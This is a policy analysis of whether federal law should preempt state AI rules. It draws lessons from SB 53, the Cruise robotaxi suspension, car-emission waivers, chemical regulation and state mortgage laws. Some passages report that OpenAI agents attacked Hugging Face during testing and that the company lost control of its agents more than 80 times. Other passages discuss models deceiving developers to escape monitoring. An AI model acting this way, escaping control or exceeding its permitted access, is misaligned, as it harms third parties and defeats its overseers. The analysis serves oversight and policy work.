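The Great American AI Act draft borrowed some of SB 53's transparency provisions, with changes. The state laws count some kinds of critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or property is lost, and the federal draft dropped that condition. However, it left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring or control. It also omitted the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require, and the anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers.

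None of these changes seems to respond to how the state laws had worked. The drafters may have dropped the harm requirement to catch dangerous incidents before anyone was harmed, which would be a good reason, but they didn't need California's experience to think of it. The omission of deception is harder to understand. A model that hides what it is doing should obviously be reported early, because its developer may no longer be able to notice what happens next.

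California's legislature saved Congress some work by finding definitions and duties that could pass in the state where many of the regulated companies are based. The companies had also begun to comply with them. This helps federal lawmakers even if nobody knows whether the duties make models safer, so borrowing the text is poor evidence that they thought the original law had succeeded.

### What companies have published

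Experience with California's law shows that a company can comply while publishing very little. Bullock cites xAI's barebones framework as an example. xAI's competitors typically publish much more, although the law requires no more of them. Much of the detail in their frameworks therefore comes from industry custom or a wish to look responsible, and they could stop providing it without breaking the law.

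SB 53 and Local Law 144 share the flaw of requiring companies to publish something without saying how good it must be. But the evidence from California is easier to interpret. When a New York employer hasn't published an audit, the law might not apply to that employer, because employers can avoid it by deciding how much weight to give a tool's score. SB 53's reach depends mainly on computing power and revenue, so anyone can see that it covers xAI and can compare xAI's framework with those of its rivals.

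Bullock thinks California was right to ask little of companies at first, and xAI's thin framework is a useful finding. It supports giving a regulator the power to set minimum standards for these documents, as the federal draft would. It doesn't show that xAI's models are more dangerous than its competitors', because a company can write a detailed framework and ignore it, or take precautions it doesn't describe.

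### Whether states can run audits

Illinois's audits are meant to close the gap between what companies write and what they do. Bullock considers the audit provisions well designed but doubts that the state can make them work. SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but defines neither. Because companies will choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who finds many faults may lose clients to one who finds few. Bullock expects this to produce a race to the bottom, with only the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit to discourage companies from hiring an auditor who approves everything.

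Illinois has no explicit power to prevent this by licensing auditors or setting rules on conflicts of interest. Bullock argues the state also lacks the expertise to oversee technical audits of companies in other states, while federal agencies have decades of experience with complex rules. New York's financial regulator has more authority, but he thinks practical and constitutional limits may keep it from closely policing California software companies.

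The record of Local Law 144 somewhat supports this argument. New York City's government is far larger than most, and the audit summaries it had to check were mostly tables of ratios, much simpler than an assessment of a frontier model. The city still missed most of the potential problems that the comptroller's staff found. Auditors under the law also work for the companies they audit. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether each tool had "passed" certain standards, and they could not find a published audit in which it had reported a failure. Employers may have chosen not to publish the failures, but the public would still have seen only good results.

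Besides lacking staff, the city department did not use its workbook for checking audits or consult the city's own technology office. A federal agency could neglect its job in the same way. Bullock himself says it is far from clear whether the Commerce Department would make frontier oversight a priority, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety.

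Bullock still wants Congress to start building a capable federal regulator, because an agency can't acquire expertise during an emergency. That is a good argument for federal audits but a weaker one for preempting state audits, because states could rely on federally licensed auditors while keeping their own requirements for companies. If Illinois required its companies to hire auditors from a federal list, it would no longer have to judge the auditors' competence itself.

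### Evidence about outcomes

Nobody has shown that any of these laws reduced discrimination or made an AI model safer. But the studies of Local Law 144 give good evidence about compliance, which legislators elsewhere could use now. When employers can decide whether a law covers them, and publishing a bad result is riskier than hiding it, applicants will find few audits. Colorado has learned mostly about politics, and the copying of SB 53 is evidence about drafting. The xAI framework gives a little evidence about compliance, from one company.

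Time alone won't produce the missing evidence. New York has no collection of audits from before the law, so nobody can tell whether hiring software has become fairer. Later audits are disappearing too, because some employers replace each one with the next at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. This would take little work compared with the hundreds of hours their team spent searching. The frontier laws are meant to prevent rare disasters, so researchers will have to judge these laws by whether companies follow their frameworks and fix the faults that auditors find.

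Rules on hiring and lending are easier to evaluate because companies make such decisions every day. SB 189 and California's rules on automated decisions both take effect on 1 January 2027 but have very different thresholds for which companies they cover (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). In Colorado, researchers could count how often people ask for human review of a decision and how often the reviewer changes it, if companies or the attorney general release the figures.

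## How local authorities detect AI harms early

An official can learn of a harm from a single complaint, while researchers need years of data to learn whether a rule works. State and city offices receive many complaints, so opponents of preemption expect them to notice AI harms before a federal agency does. Early warning means finding a harm that few people yet know about, as some state officials did with mortgage lending before the 2008 crisis. States also act first on harms that newspapers have already reported, which can protect people sooner but isn't early warning, because the country would have known about the harm anyway.

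### How much sooner more watchers find a harm

Suppose a federal body and *n* states are looking for a hidden harm. The federal body has a steady chance of finding it, at a rate of *m* per year, and each state has a steady chance at a rate of *s* per year. If they search independently, their rates add up, and the expected wait until someone finds the harm is 1/(*m* + *ns*) years.

If the federal body's detection rate, *m*, is 0.25 per year, it would take four years on average to detect a harm alone. A single state with a rate of 0.05 would take twenty years, but ten such states would add 0.5 to the federal rate and cut the average wait to sixteen months. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real rates for AI.

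The gain shrinks if the states all depend on the same information. Suppose the ten states would learn of the harm only from one newspaper, which uncovers it at a rate of 0.05. All ten would find out at once, so together they add 0.05 to the total rate instead of 0.5. Another forty states relying on the same newspaper would not raise the rate further.

| Who is looking | Combined rate per year | Expected wait |
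|---|---|---|
| Federal body alone | 0.25 | 4 years |
| Federal body and ten states with separate sources | 0.75 | 16 months |
| Federal body and ten states with one shared source | 0.30 | 40 months |
| Federal body alone, with its rate tripled | 0.75 | 16 months |

The last row shows the best outcome preemption could achieve in this example. If a federal law stopped the ten states from monitoring AI harms but required companies to report to the federal government, and those reports tripled the federal detection rate, harms would be detected just as quickly. A moratorium would not raise the federal rate. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would be more common with ten states monitoring as well.

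### Four channels, and which ones preemption closes

States find out about AI harms in four main ways. They can require companies to report incidents, which in principle works even when nobody outside the company has noticed anything. They can require permits, which let a regulator question a company and stop it from operating if its answers are unsatisfactory. Attorneys general can investigate suspected violations and subpoena documents or testimony. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, and some of these later become public.

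The table shows what would happen to each channel under a floor, a ceiling limited to frontier safety, and a moratorium on AI-specific rules, assuming in each case that general laws survive.

| Channel | Floor | Frontier-safety ceiling | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Open | Closed, unless states may copy the federal duty or see the federal reports | Closed |
| Permits | Open | Closed for frontier models, open for other uses of AI | Probably closed |
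| Attorney-general investigations | Open | Open under general laws | Open under general laws |
| Documents from lawsuits | Open | Open for general claims, such as negligence | Open for general claims |

Investigations and lawsuits are the most likely to survive preemption because they can rest on general laws, but people disagree about which laws count as general. Steve Elkins, the legislator who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the 2025 moratorium would probably have preempted the law's provisions on profiling consumers, although they never mention AI. Collin Walke, who led similar efforts in Oklahoma, didn't expect privacy laws to be affected. A company under investigation would have had a strong incentive to argue for Elkins's reading. A federal law that barred injury claims against developers would also end those lawsuits as a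 way to detect harms, whatever happened to the other methods.

### What each regulator knew about Cruise

The best-documented test of the permit channel involves Cruise, a General Motors company that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

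KQED reported that public opposition to driverless cars was already growing in San Francisco and that Cruise cars had been in a handful of recent crashes. But the state issued the permits, so the city could not suspend them. According to Smart Cities Dive, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, was already investigating Cruise cars that stopped in the road. It opened another investigation, on pedestrian safety, after the crash.

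The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol met with Cruise the day after the crash. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the DMV wrote that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise didn't mention any further movement. The DMV learned of the dragging only from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October.

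Cruise disputed this, saying it had shared the full video with the DMV, the state utilities commission and NHTSA shortly after the crash. It later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers found that Cruise had meant to play the whole video in its meetings with regulators, but connection problems had sometimes prevented this (Fortune, 2024). Cruise's staff never pointed out the dragging aloud, preferring to let the video "speak for itself". According to Luu's published notes on the lawyers' report, NHTSA and the utilities commission made complaints similar to the DMV's. Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false report, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

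State and federal regulators were therefore relying on the same unreliable source. The DMV overcame this because its officials compared what they knew with officials at another agency. The DMV's order doesn't name that agency, so it is unclear from the order whether a city, state or federal official noticed the dragging first. The episode is good evidence for involving several agencies, but weaker evidence that states in particular detect harms sooner.

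The state's power to act is clearer. Misrepresenting safety information is a ground for suspension under California's rules, so the DMV could punish Cruise for its silence without first proving in court that the company had caused an injury. Twenty-two days after the crash, Cruise had to take its driverless cars off California's roads. Michigan Public (2024) reported that by January 2024 Cruise had paused driverless rides in every market, and that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating. A judge at the state utilities commission also ordered Cruise to attach the Quinn Emanuel lawyers' report to a settlement motion, and the company released the report to the public that month.

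A federal ceiling on frontier safety rules wouldn't affect robotaxi permits, because a robotaxi's software isn't a frontier model. The 2025 House moratorium covered all kinds of AI systems, so it would have put the permit rules in doubt.

### Chatbots and teenagers

State action on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or confidants, has mostly come after the harm was public. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, and a few weeks later California Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters he had discussed the lawsuit with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Bonta also mentions other reports of harm to children in Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Italy's privacy regulator had issued orders against chatbots well before then.

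Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and in June filed a civil suit, which its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced as the first of its kind by a state. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes the evidence, which included Raine's death and a shooting at Florida State University whose accused gunman had allegedly used ChatGPT. Both were already national news. In the complaint, the attorney general claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. All other allegations are made on "information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff thinks they are true but has yet to prove them.

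Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by November 2026. That is a lot of enforcement, but it reflects much less detection than the number of lawsuits suggests, because the states were responding to many of the same reports. A grieving family and its lawyers brought the best-known case to light, and a federal agency could have read their complaint as easily as Florida did.

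The suits may still uncover new information. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, and if the case proceeds far enough, his lawyers can demand the documents. They would lose that chance if Congress displaced state consumer-protection and negligence law, but a ban on only AI-specific rules would leave most of the Florida suit intact.

### The incident reports California didn't get

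Under California's SB 53, the state was supposed to learn about dangers before they reached the news. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), giving the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's own use of a model. The largest developers must also send confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Cal OES runs a reporting portal that the public can also use.

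The number of reports received so far is not public, because the reports are exempt from public-records law and the office's first annual report to the legislature is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by some 700 OpenAI agents exposed gaps in SB 53's reporting requirements. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the law covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as injury, death or dangerous deception by a model. OpenAI's agents were being evaluated, and nobody was hurt. The law also missed incidents at Anthropic and Meta that were disclosed later. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

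Legislators had chosen some of these limits. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that restricted certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The same amendments barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models, which removed a possible local channel for detecting harms just as the state was creating its own. State Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, a stricter bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. He has an interest in that conclusion, but the bill would at least have required outside audits.

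The failure has little to do with which level of government receives the reports. New York and Illinois have a similar harm condition, so all three states may miss the same incidents. The draft Great American AI Act dropped the condition and might have covered the attack. A company can also volunteer a report, as OpenAI did in Europe. Hennis (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the EU's AI Act may not have required that report.

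California has responded to the gap quickly. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered agencies to draft new safety rules, including the "kill switch" requirement he had once vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, his office announced next steps towards mandatory standards.

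In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and want California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state could do so if federal law set only minimum requirements, but Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would probably stop it from demanding more than the federal reports contain.

### What the OpenAI investigation turned up

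Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the same attack, months after it became public. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told OpenAI, which announced it in July. Other states also acted before Bonta did. By early August, fifteen attorneys general led by Iowa's had told OpenAI to preserve its records, as MLex reported in *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), and Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. Bonta opened his investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September.

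In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On those figures, the state found out through its investigation about more than 50 incidents that the public hadn't heard about.

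It learned little else about them. Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had published technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified.

In the independent investigation, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Unlike researchers whom a company invites in, an attorney general can investigate without agreeing to such terms, but may have to go to court to get answers.

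Bonta is relying on California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to all businesses. Most preemption bills would leave such laws in place but block SB 53's reporting requirement. In this case, the general laws produced more public information than SB 53 did, partly because SB 53's definition is so narrow. But Bonta had no reason to ask his questions until the attack was in the news. A broader reporting duty might have alerted the state to the earlier incidents before July.

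Preemption could also limit what California can do with its findings. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests models. If the FRONTIER Act were in force, OpenAI could argue that such an order interfered with the federal scheme, as the carmaker successfully argued in *Geier*. A judge might then let the state investigate the incidents but refuse to order the change. The money at stake is modest by comparison, at $2,500 per proven violation for each defendant, unless the court counts many violations.

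By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission was also reported to be investigating OpenAI and other developers, as Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. All these governments were investigating an incident that Hugging Face had found.

### The case for a central detector

A federal body has some advantages that states can't match, even together. It can compare a company's report with classified intelligence, which matters if a foreign government has stolen a model. It can also afford specialists who test frontier models full time, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services must also handle earthquakes and wildfires.

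Collecting reports in one place would also reveal patterns that the simple model leaves out. Suppose a fault in diagnostic software causes one extra death a year in each state. A state health department would probably put its one case down to ordinary error. Someone reading all fifty reports might notice that they all involved the same software. If the states collect reports separately and don't share them, they may never find the fault.

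These advantages depend on a federal body that works. The government evaluates AI models through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, is supposed to set up an information-sharing centre for AI threats. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to ask how staffing changes have affected the Center and how staffing and budget cuts have weakened CISA's ability to detect attacks. If cuts reduced the federal rate in the earlier example from 0.25 to 0.1, the wait would rise from four years to ten with no states looking, but only from sixteen months to twenty with ten independent states.

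The country can detect AI harms centrally and still keep state reporting channels open. SB 53 already lets California share incident reports with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025). Cal OES can also accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. A developer could then file one report for both governments. States would still have to wait for a federal warning about harms that only intelligence agencies can see, because classified information wouldn't reach them so easily.

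## Environmental law: car emissions and chemicals

Two environmental statutes set national rules for an industry without ending all state experiments. The Clean Air Act lets one state, California, write its own standards for new cars. The Toxic Substances Control Act makes states wait while a federal agency studies a chemical, but only for a limited time. Both have been in place long enough to compare with what Congress is now considering for AI.

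### How California kept its own car rules

In the early 1960s California set the country's first limits on car emissions because of the smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, after the companies lost, they argued that California was a special case that nobody else needed to follow, and they called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules.

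Congress authorised federal emission standards in 1965 but didn't preempt state ones. Two years later it barred states from setting standards for new vehicles, worried about what an appeals court would later call "an anarchic patchwork". The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) explains that Congress made an exception for California, which can apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. Only a state that had adopted its own standards before 30 March 1966 qualifies, and California was the only one (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

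Congress expected to learn from the exception. In a 2026 opinion in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes the only remark about the waiver in the congressional debate. Senator George Murphy of California promised that his state would act as "a testing agent for various types of controls" and that the whole country would benefit from the research.

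To get a waiver, California must determine that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. It can therefore be laxer on one pollutant to be stricter on another. The EPA can refuse only on narrow grounds, such as a finding that California doesn't need separate standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". The agency has granted more than 100 waivers and fully denied only one.

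### Two standards and one author

In 1977 Congress added section 177, which lets other states adopt California's standards. They must copy the standards exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. If the federal limit for a pollutant is 1.0 gram per mile and California's is 0.6, New York can choose either limit but not 0.8. A carmaker therefore has to design for only two limits, however many states join California.

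Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, presents the Clean Air Act as a model for AI because federal standards set a baseline and states can go further. That describes the act's treatment of factories and power plants well, but new vehicles are the exception, as the National Academies note in *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*. For cars, every state except California must choose between the federal standards and California's.

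The second standard is worth designing for because so many people live under it. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, estimated that the states following its standards accounted for 39.7% of new cars and other light vehicles. Vermont's food-labeling requirement applied to a much smaller market.

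The cap works less well when California regulates what companies sell rather than how they build it. Its latest car rule set a minimum electric share of new-car sales, rising from 35% in 2026 to 100% in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). Each state that copies the quota applies it to its own sales. A company can meet ten states' exhaust limits with one clean engine, but to meet their quotas it may have to find enough electric-car buyers in each state, including some where demand is much weaker than in California.

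Relying on a single experimenter also avoids much of the free-riding problem, if the state wants the rules for its own sake. California does, because its mountains and weather trap pollution, and it has seven of the ten worst areas in the country for ozone. But with only one state experimenting, the country tests only one alternative at a time. If 0.8 grams would have been the best limit, no state can show that unless California tries it.

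### What the country learned about cars

An appeals court found in 1979 that the federal government had "drawn heavily on the California experience" and had largely borrowed its first emission standards from the state. The table gives some of the main examples.

| Requirement | In California | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exhaust | 1966 models | 1968 models |
| On-board diagnostics, which detect faults in a car's emission controls | 1988 | Congress required them in 1990 |
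| Limits on greenhouse gases | 2009 models | 2012 models |
| A minimum share of zero-emission cars | Adopted in 1990 | Never |

The exhaust limits are the best example of what a state can learn by regulating. Carmakers had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. State law made controls compulsory once officials had approved at least two devices, and in 1964 they approved four, all from outside suppliers. The carmakers then found that they could meet the limits on their 1966 models with their own designs. By the time federal officials had to set a national standard, they knew that the industry could meet one and that its estimate had been too pessimistic.

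This kind of lesson applies well in other places, because an engine that passes the test in Los Angeles will also pass it in Ohio. A study of how much Los Angeles residents gained from cleaner cars would be little help in estimating the gains in Ohio, because the air in Los Angeles is unusual.

Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, found that the air pollution new American vehicles emit per mile has fallen by more than 99% since federal standards began, and that exhaust standards caused most of the decline. That finding covers the standards as a whole. California's contribution is harder to measure, because federal regulators might have reached the same limits without it, only later. The gaps between the state and national rules were also only two or three years, so researchers have a short period in which to compare them.

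California's mandate for zero-emission cars failed, at least at first. In 1990 the state ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold there in 1998 emission-free, rising to 10% in 2003. Batteries didn't improve quickly enough to meet that schedule. In 1996 the state dropped the targets for the years before 2003, and it later let companies meet much of the remaining requirement with hybrids and very clean petrol cars.

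This mistake did little harm to the rest of the country, as Justice Brandeis had hoped would be the case with state experiments. New York had copied the mandate and wanted to keep it after California retreated. In 1998 a federal appeals court stopped New York, because section 177 lets states copy only rules that California still has. Section 177 limited the damage from a bad rule, but it also prevented New York from finding out whether the original targets would have worked with more time.

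California kept revising its mandate, and later versions went better. In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew part of the waiver that allowed them. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen still made agreements with the state to keep reducing emissions. They had already invested in cleaner fleets, and demand for electric cars was growing. When companies volunteer to follow a rule, that is fairly good evidence that they find it workable, though these five may also have expected the waiver to be restored, as it was in 2022.

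### The revocations of 2025 and 2026

Other carmakers, including Toyota and General Motors, lobbied for relief from the newest rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026). In February 2025 the EPA announced that it would treat three recent waivers as federal "rules" and send them to Congress. The waivers covered the electric-car quotas, a similar programme for trucks, and limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy engines.

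The label mattered because the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel an agency's rule by simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. The agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorises it. The EPA had always maintained that waivers were not rules, and both the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed with that earlier position. The Senate got around this objection with a procedural vote, and President Trump signed the three cancellations on 12 June 2025.

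California and ten other states sued the same day. They mainly claim that the federal government exceeded its authority and violated the separation of powers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States*. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam said that some of the claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. Vadum's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* (2026) reports that he also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted. In July an appeals court ruled that trade groups for carmakers and dealers could join the case on the government's side, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. The suit was still pending in September.

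Meanwhile, the EPA tried the same approach again. In June 2026 it sent Congress four more waivers, including the 2009 waiver that allowed California's first greenhouse-gas limits, and in July it sent two more. This time California went to court before Congress voted. On 2 September Judge Howell blocked the EPA from treating the waivers as rules and ordered it to restore the earlier position. The agency was "considering immediate appeal options", according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*.

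Howell's ruling may not help with the 2025 cancellations. UCLA law professor Ann Carlson explains in Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers* that Howell stopped an agency before Congress had acted, whereas Gilliam would have to undo something Congress has already done, which judges are more reluctant to do.

The cancellations ended the experiment before it produced results. The 35% electric quota applied to 2026 models, which had barely gone on sale when Trump signed the cancellations, so nobody will learn from California whether carmakers could have met it. Having a single state experiment is efficient, but because every other state's rule has to copy California's, Congress could cancel them all with the same three votes. If a dozen states had written their own electric-car rules, opponents would have needed a broader law to remove them.

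### How the chemicals pause works

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 displaced little state law in its first forty years, mainly because the EPA did little under it. The agency restricted only a handful of the chemicals already on the market, and states filled the gap with their own bans. In 2016 Congress strengthened the EPA's powers and duties, and chemical companies got broader preemption in return. The most unusual part of the bargain is a temporary bar on new state restrictions, which lawyers call pause preemption.

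It works in five steps.

1. The EPA designates a chemical as high-priority, which starts a formal evaluation of its risks. States can still restrict the chemical.
2. The EPA publishes the scope of the evaluation, listing the uses and hazards it will study. It has six months to do this. From then on, states may not adopt new restrictions on those uses and hazards, but they can go on enforcing restrictions they already have.
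3. The pause ends when the EPA publishes the evaluation or when its deadline passes, whichever comes first. The deadline is three years after the designation, and the agency can extend it by six months.
4. If the EPA finds no unreasonable risk, states lose the power to restrict the chemical for the uses and hazards it studied. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule, normally within two years. States can legislate in the meantime.
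5. When the federal rule takes effect, it displaces state restrictions on the matters it covers, apart from those that states imposed before 22 April 2016 and those that are identical to the federal rule.

The pause therefore lasts at most three years if the EPA publishes the scope on time. A state can also apply for an exemption. The EPA must grant one if the state's concern is based on peer-reviewed science and its rule would neither conflict with federal law nor unduly burden interstate commerce. If the agency doesn't decide within 110 days, the state can go ahead.

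The third step protects states from a slow agency. Under the 2016 law, if the EPA's evaluation is late, the pause ends and states can regulate again, so companies that want uniform rules have some reason to want the EPA to finish on time. If the pause instead lasted until the EPA finished, the agency could block every state indefinitely by doing nothing, and companies that disliked regulation would have reason to hope for delay.

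### A flame retardant called TCEP

TCEP is a flame retardant that manufacturers have added to foam and plastics. California listed it as a carcinogen in 1992. In 2011, New York banned it from products for young children, starting in December 2013. The EPA designated it a high-priority chemical in 2019.

| Date | What the EPA did | Could a state pass a new restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Designated TCEP and 19 other chemicals as high-priority | Yes |
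| September 2020 | Published the scope | No |
| June 2023 | Missed the latest possible deadline | Yes |
| September 2024 | Published its evaluation, finding an unreasonable risk | Yes, until a federal rule takes effect |

So the pause kept states from adopting new restrictions on TCEP for less than three years, and it ended 15 months before the EPA finished evaluating the chemical. The same happened with the other 19 chemicals, because the agency hadn't finished evaluating any of them by June 2023. New York's ban stayed in force throughout, and because it dates from before April 2016, a federal rule won't preempt it either.

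New York's children had more than ten years of protection before the EPA reached its conclusion. The state acted early but didn't discover the risk, since experiments on rats had already linked TCEP to cancer. The sequence also doesn't prove that the EPA learned from New York, because the agency had to do its own evaluation whatever the states had done. But if the 1976 act had barred states from regulating any chemical that the EPA might one day study, New York would have had to wait for an evaluation that didn't begin until 2019.

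The pause also covers only the chemicals that the EPA has chosen to evaluate. PFAS are a large family of long-lasting chemicals found in products such as non-stick pans. By the end of 2024 the EPA had not designated any of them as high-priority, so Minnesota was free to ban PFAS in cookware and ten other kinds of product from January 2025.

A flaw in this design is that the pause begins when the EPA decides what to study, which is when it knows least. A state that expects a pause has a reason to legislate before it starts, with less evidence than it would have a year or two later.

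### Which differences matter for AI

Regulators can measure exhaust by running a car on rollers, and the result in grams per mile means the same thing in Sacramento as in Washington. Nobody has a comparable test for catastrophic risk, and New York City's impact ratios show how unreliable even a simple measure of bias can be. Poor measurement weakens the case for keeping many different rules, and a supporter of preemption could say that the country loses little by giving up experiments whose results it can't interpret. Poor measurement weakens the case for a permanent ceiling at least as much, because Congress would have to choose its single standard using the same poor measures, and a mistake would then apply everywhere.

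Pollution is also partly local. Californians breathed the smog, so their legislature had a strong reason to act without waiting for others. Hiring software and hospital diagnostics are similar, because the people they harm can complain to their own state's officials. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could happen anywhere, and each state would get only a small share of the benefit from preventing it. This is a good reason for a federal rule on frontier safety, but a weaker reason to stop states from adding to it, since a state willing to pay for extra precautions also protects everyone else.

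The difference that most favours preemption is that a carmaker can build separate California and federal versions of the same car, but a developer can't do the same with a frontier model. It would train to the stricter standard everywhere, so capping the number of standards at two would save little. Fu and Phillips-Robins reach a similar conclusion on economic grounds, finding the case for federal rules strongest for model development, which has high fixed costs and a national market, and weaker for uses of AI such as screening mortgage applications. An AI waiver modelled on California's would therefore fit rules on deployment better than rules on training.

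The speed of change in AI mostly counts against preemption. A two-year notice period for car rules does the country little harm because carmakers plan models years ahead, and a chemical like TCEP doesn't change during a pause. The Great American AI Act draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, about as long as the pause on chemicals. California's incident-reporting law was about seven months old when the attack on Hugging Face exposed its gaps. If a federal law has similar gaps, states that can't add to it may have to wait years for Congress to fix them. State rules become outdated just as quickly, but fifty legislatures have more chances than one to notice and respond.

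Even when the Toxic Substances Control Act bars states from restricting a chemical, whether during a pause or after a federal rule takes effect, they can still require companies to report information about it that no federal law already requires. The FRONTIER Act would do almost the reverse. It would stop states from demanding new information about catastrophic risks but leave them some room to forbid the release of a dangerous model. If the aim is to save companies from redesigning their products for each state, the chemicals law comes closer to achieving it, with much less loss of knowledge.

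## Consumer finance: state lending laws before the 2008 crisis

In 2004 a federal bank regulator exempted national banks from state laws against abusive mortgages, while many competing lenders in the same states still had to obey those laws. The regulator adopted no equivalent limits, so for national banks the exemption worked much like the AI moratorium the House passed in 2025. Because the exemption covered only some lenders, researchers could later compare them with the rest.

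### What the state laws required

Congress had legislated first, with a 1994 statute called HOEPA that restricts the terms of mortgages whose interest rates or fees exceed certain limits. According to *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010), those limits were so high that lenders made virtually no loans covered by the statute between 2002 and 2006.

North Carolina went further in 1999, banning prepayment penalties (fees for paying off a loan early) on most smaller home loans and refinancing that did not benefit the borrower. For the most expensive loans, lenders had to check that the borrower could afford the payments, and the borrower had to see a counsellor first. Other states added limits on fees, balloon payments (large sums due at the end of a loan) and negative amortisation (monthly payments so low that the debt grows).

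In *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements*, Whalen (2004) reports that Georgia and more than 30 other states had laws against predatory lending by early 2004. Many of these laws did little. Ding and colleagues classify only about 20 states as having strong laws before 2007. Eight others had mostly copied HOEPA, in several cases to stop their own cities from imposing stricter rules.

Georgia's predatory lending law took effect in October 2002 and was considered the toughest in the country, according to CU Times' *OCC Preempts Georgia Predatory Lending Law, Proposes Preemption Clarifying Rule* (2003). It let some borrowers sue whoever had bought their loan, with no limit on damages, and credit-rating agencies refused to rate securities containing such loans. Georgia amended the law in March 2003. Other states could quickly learn from this how far they could extend liability.

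### The exemption of 2004

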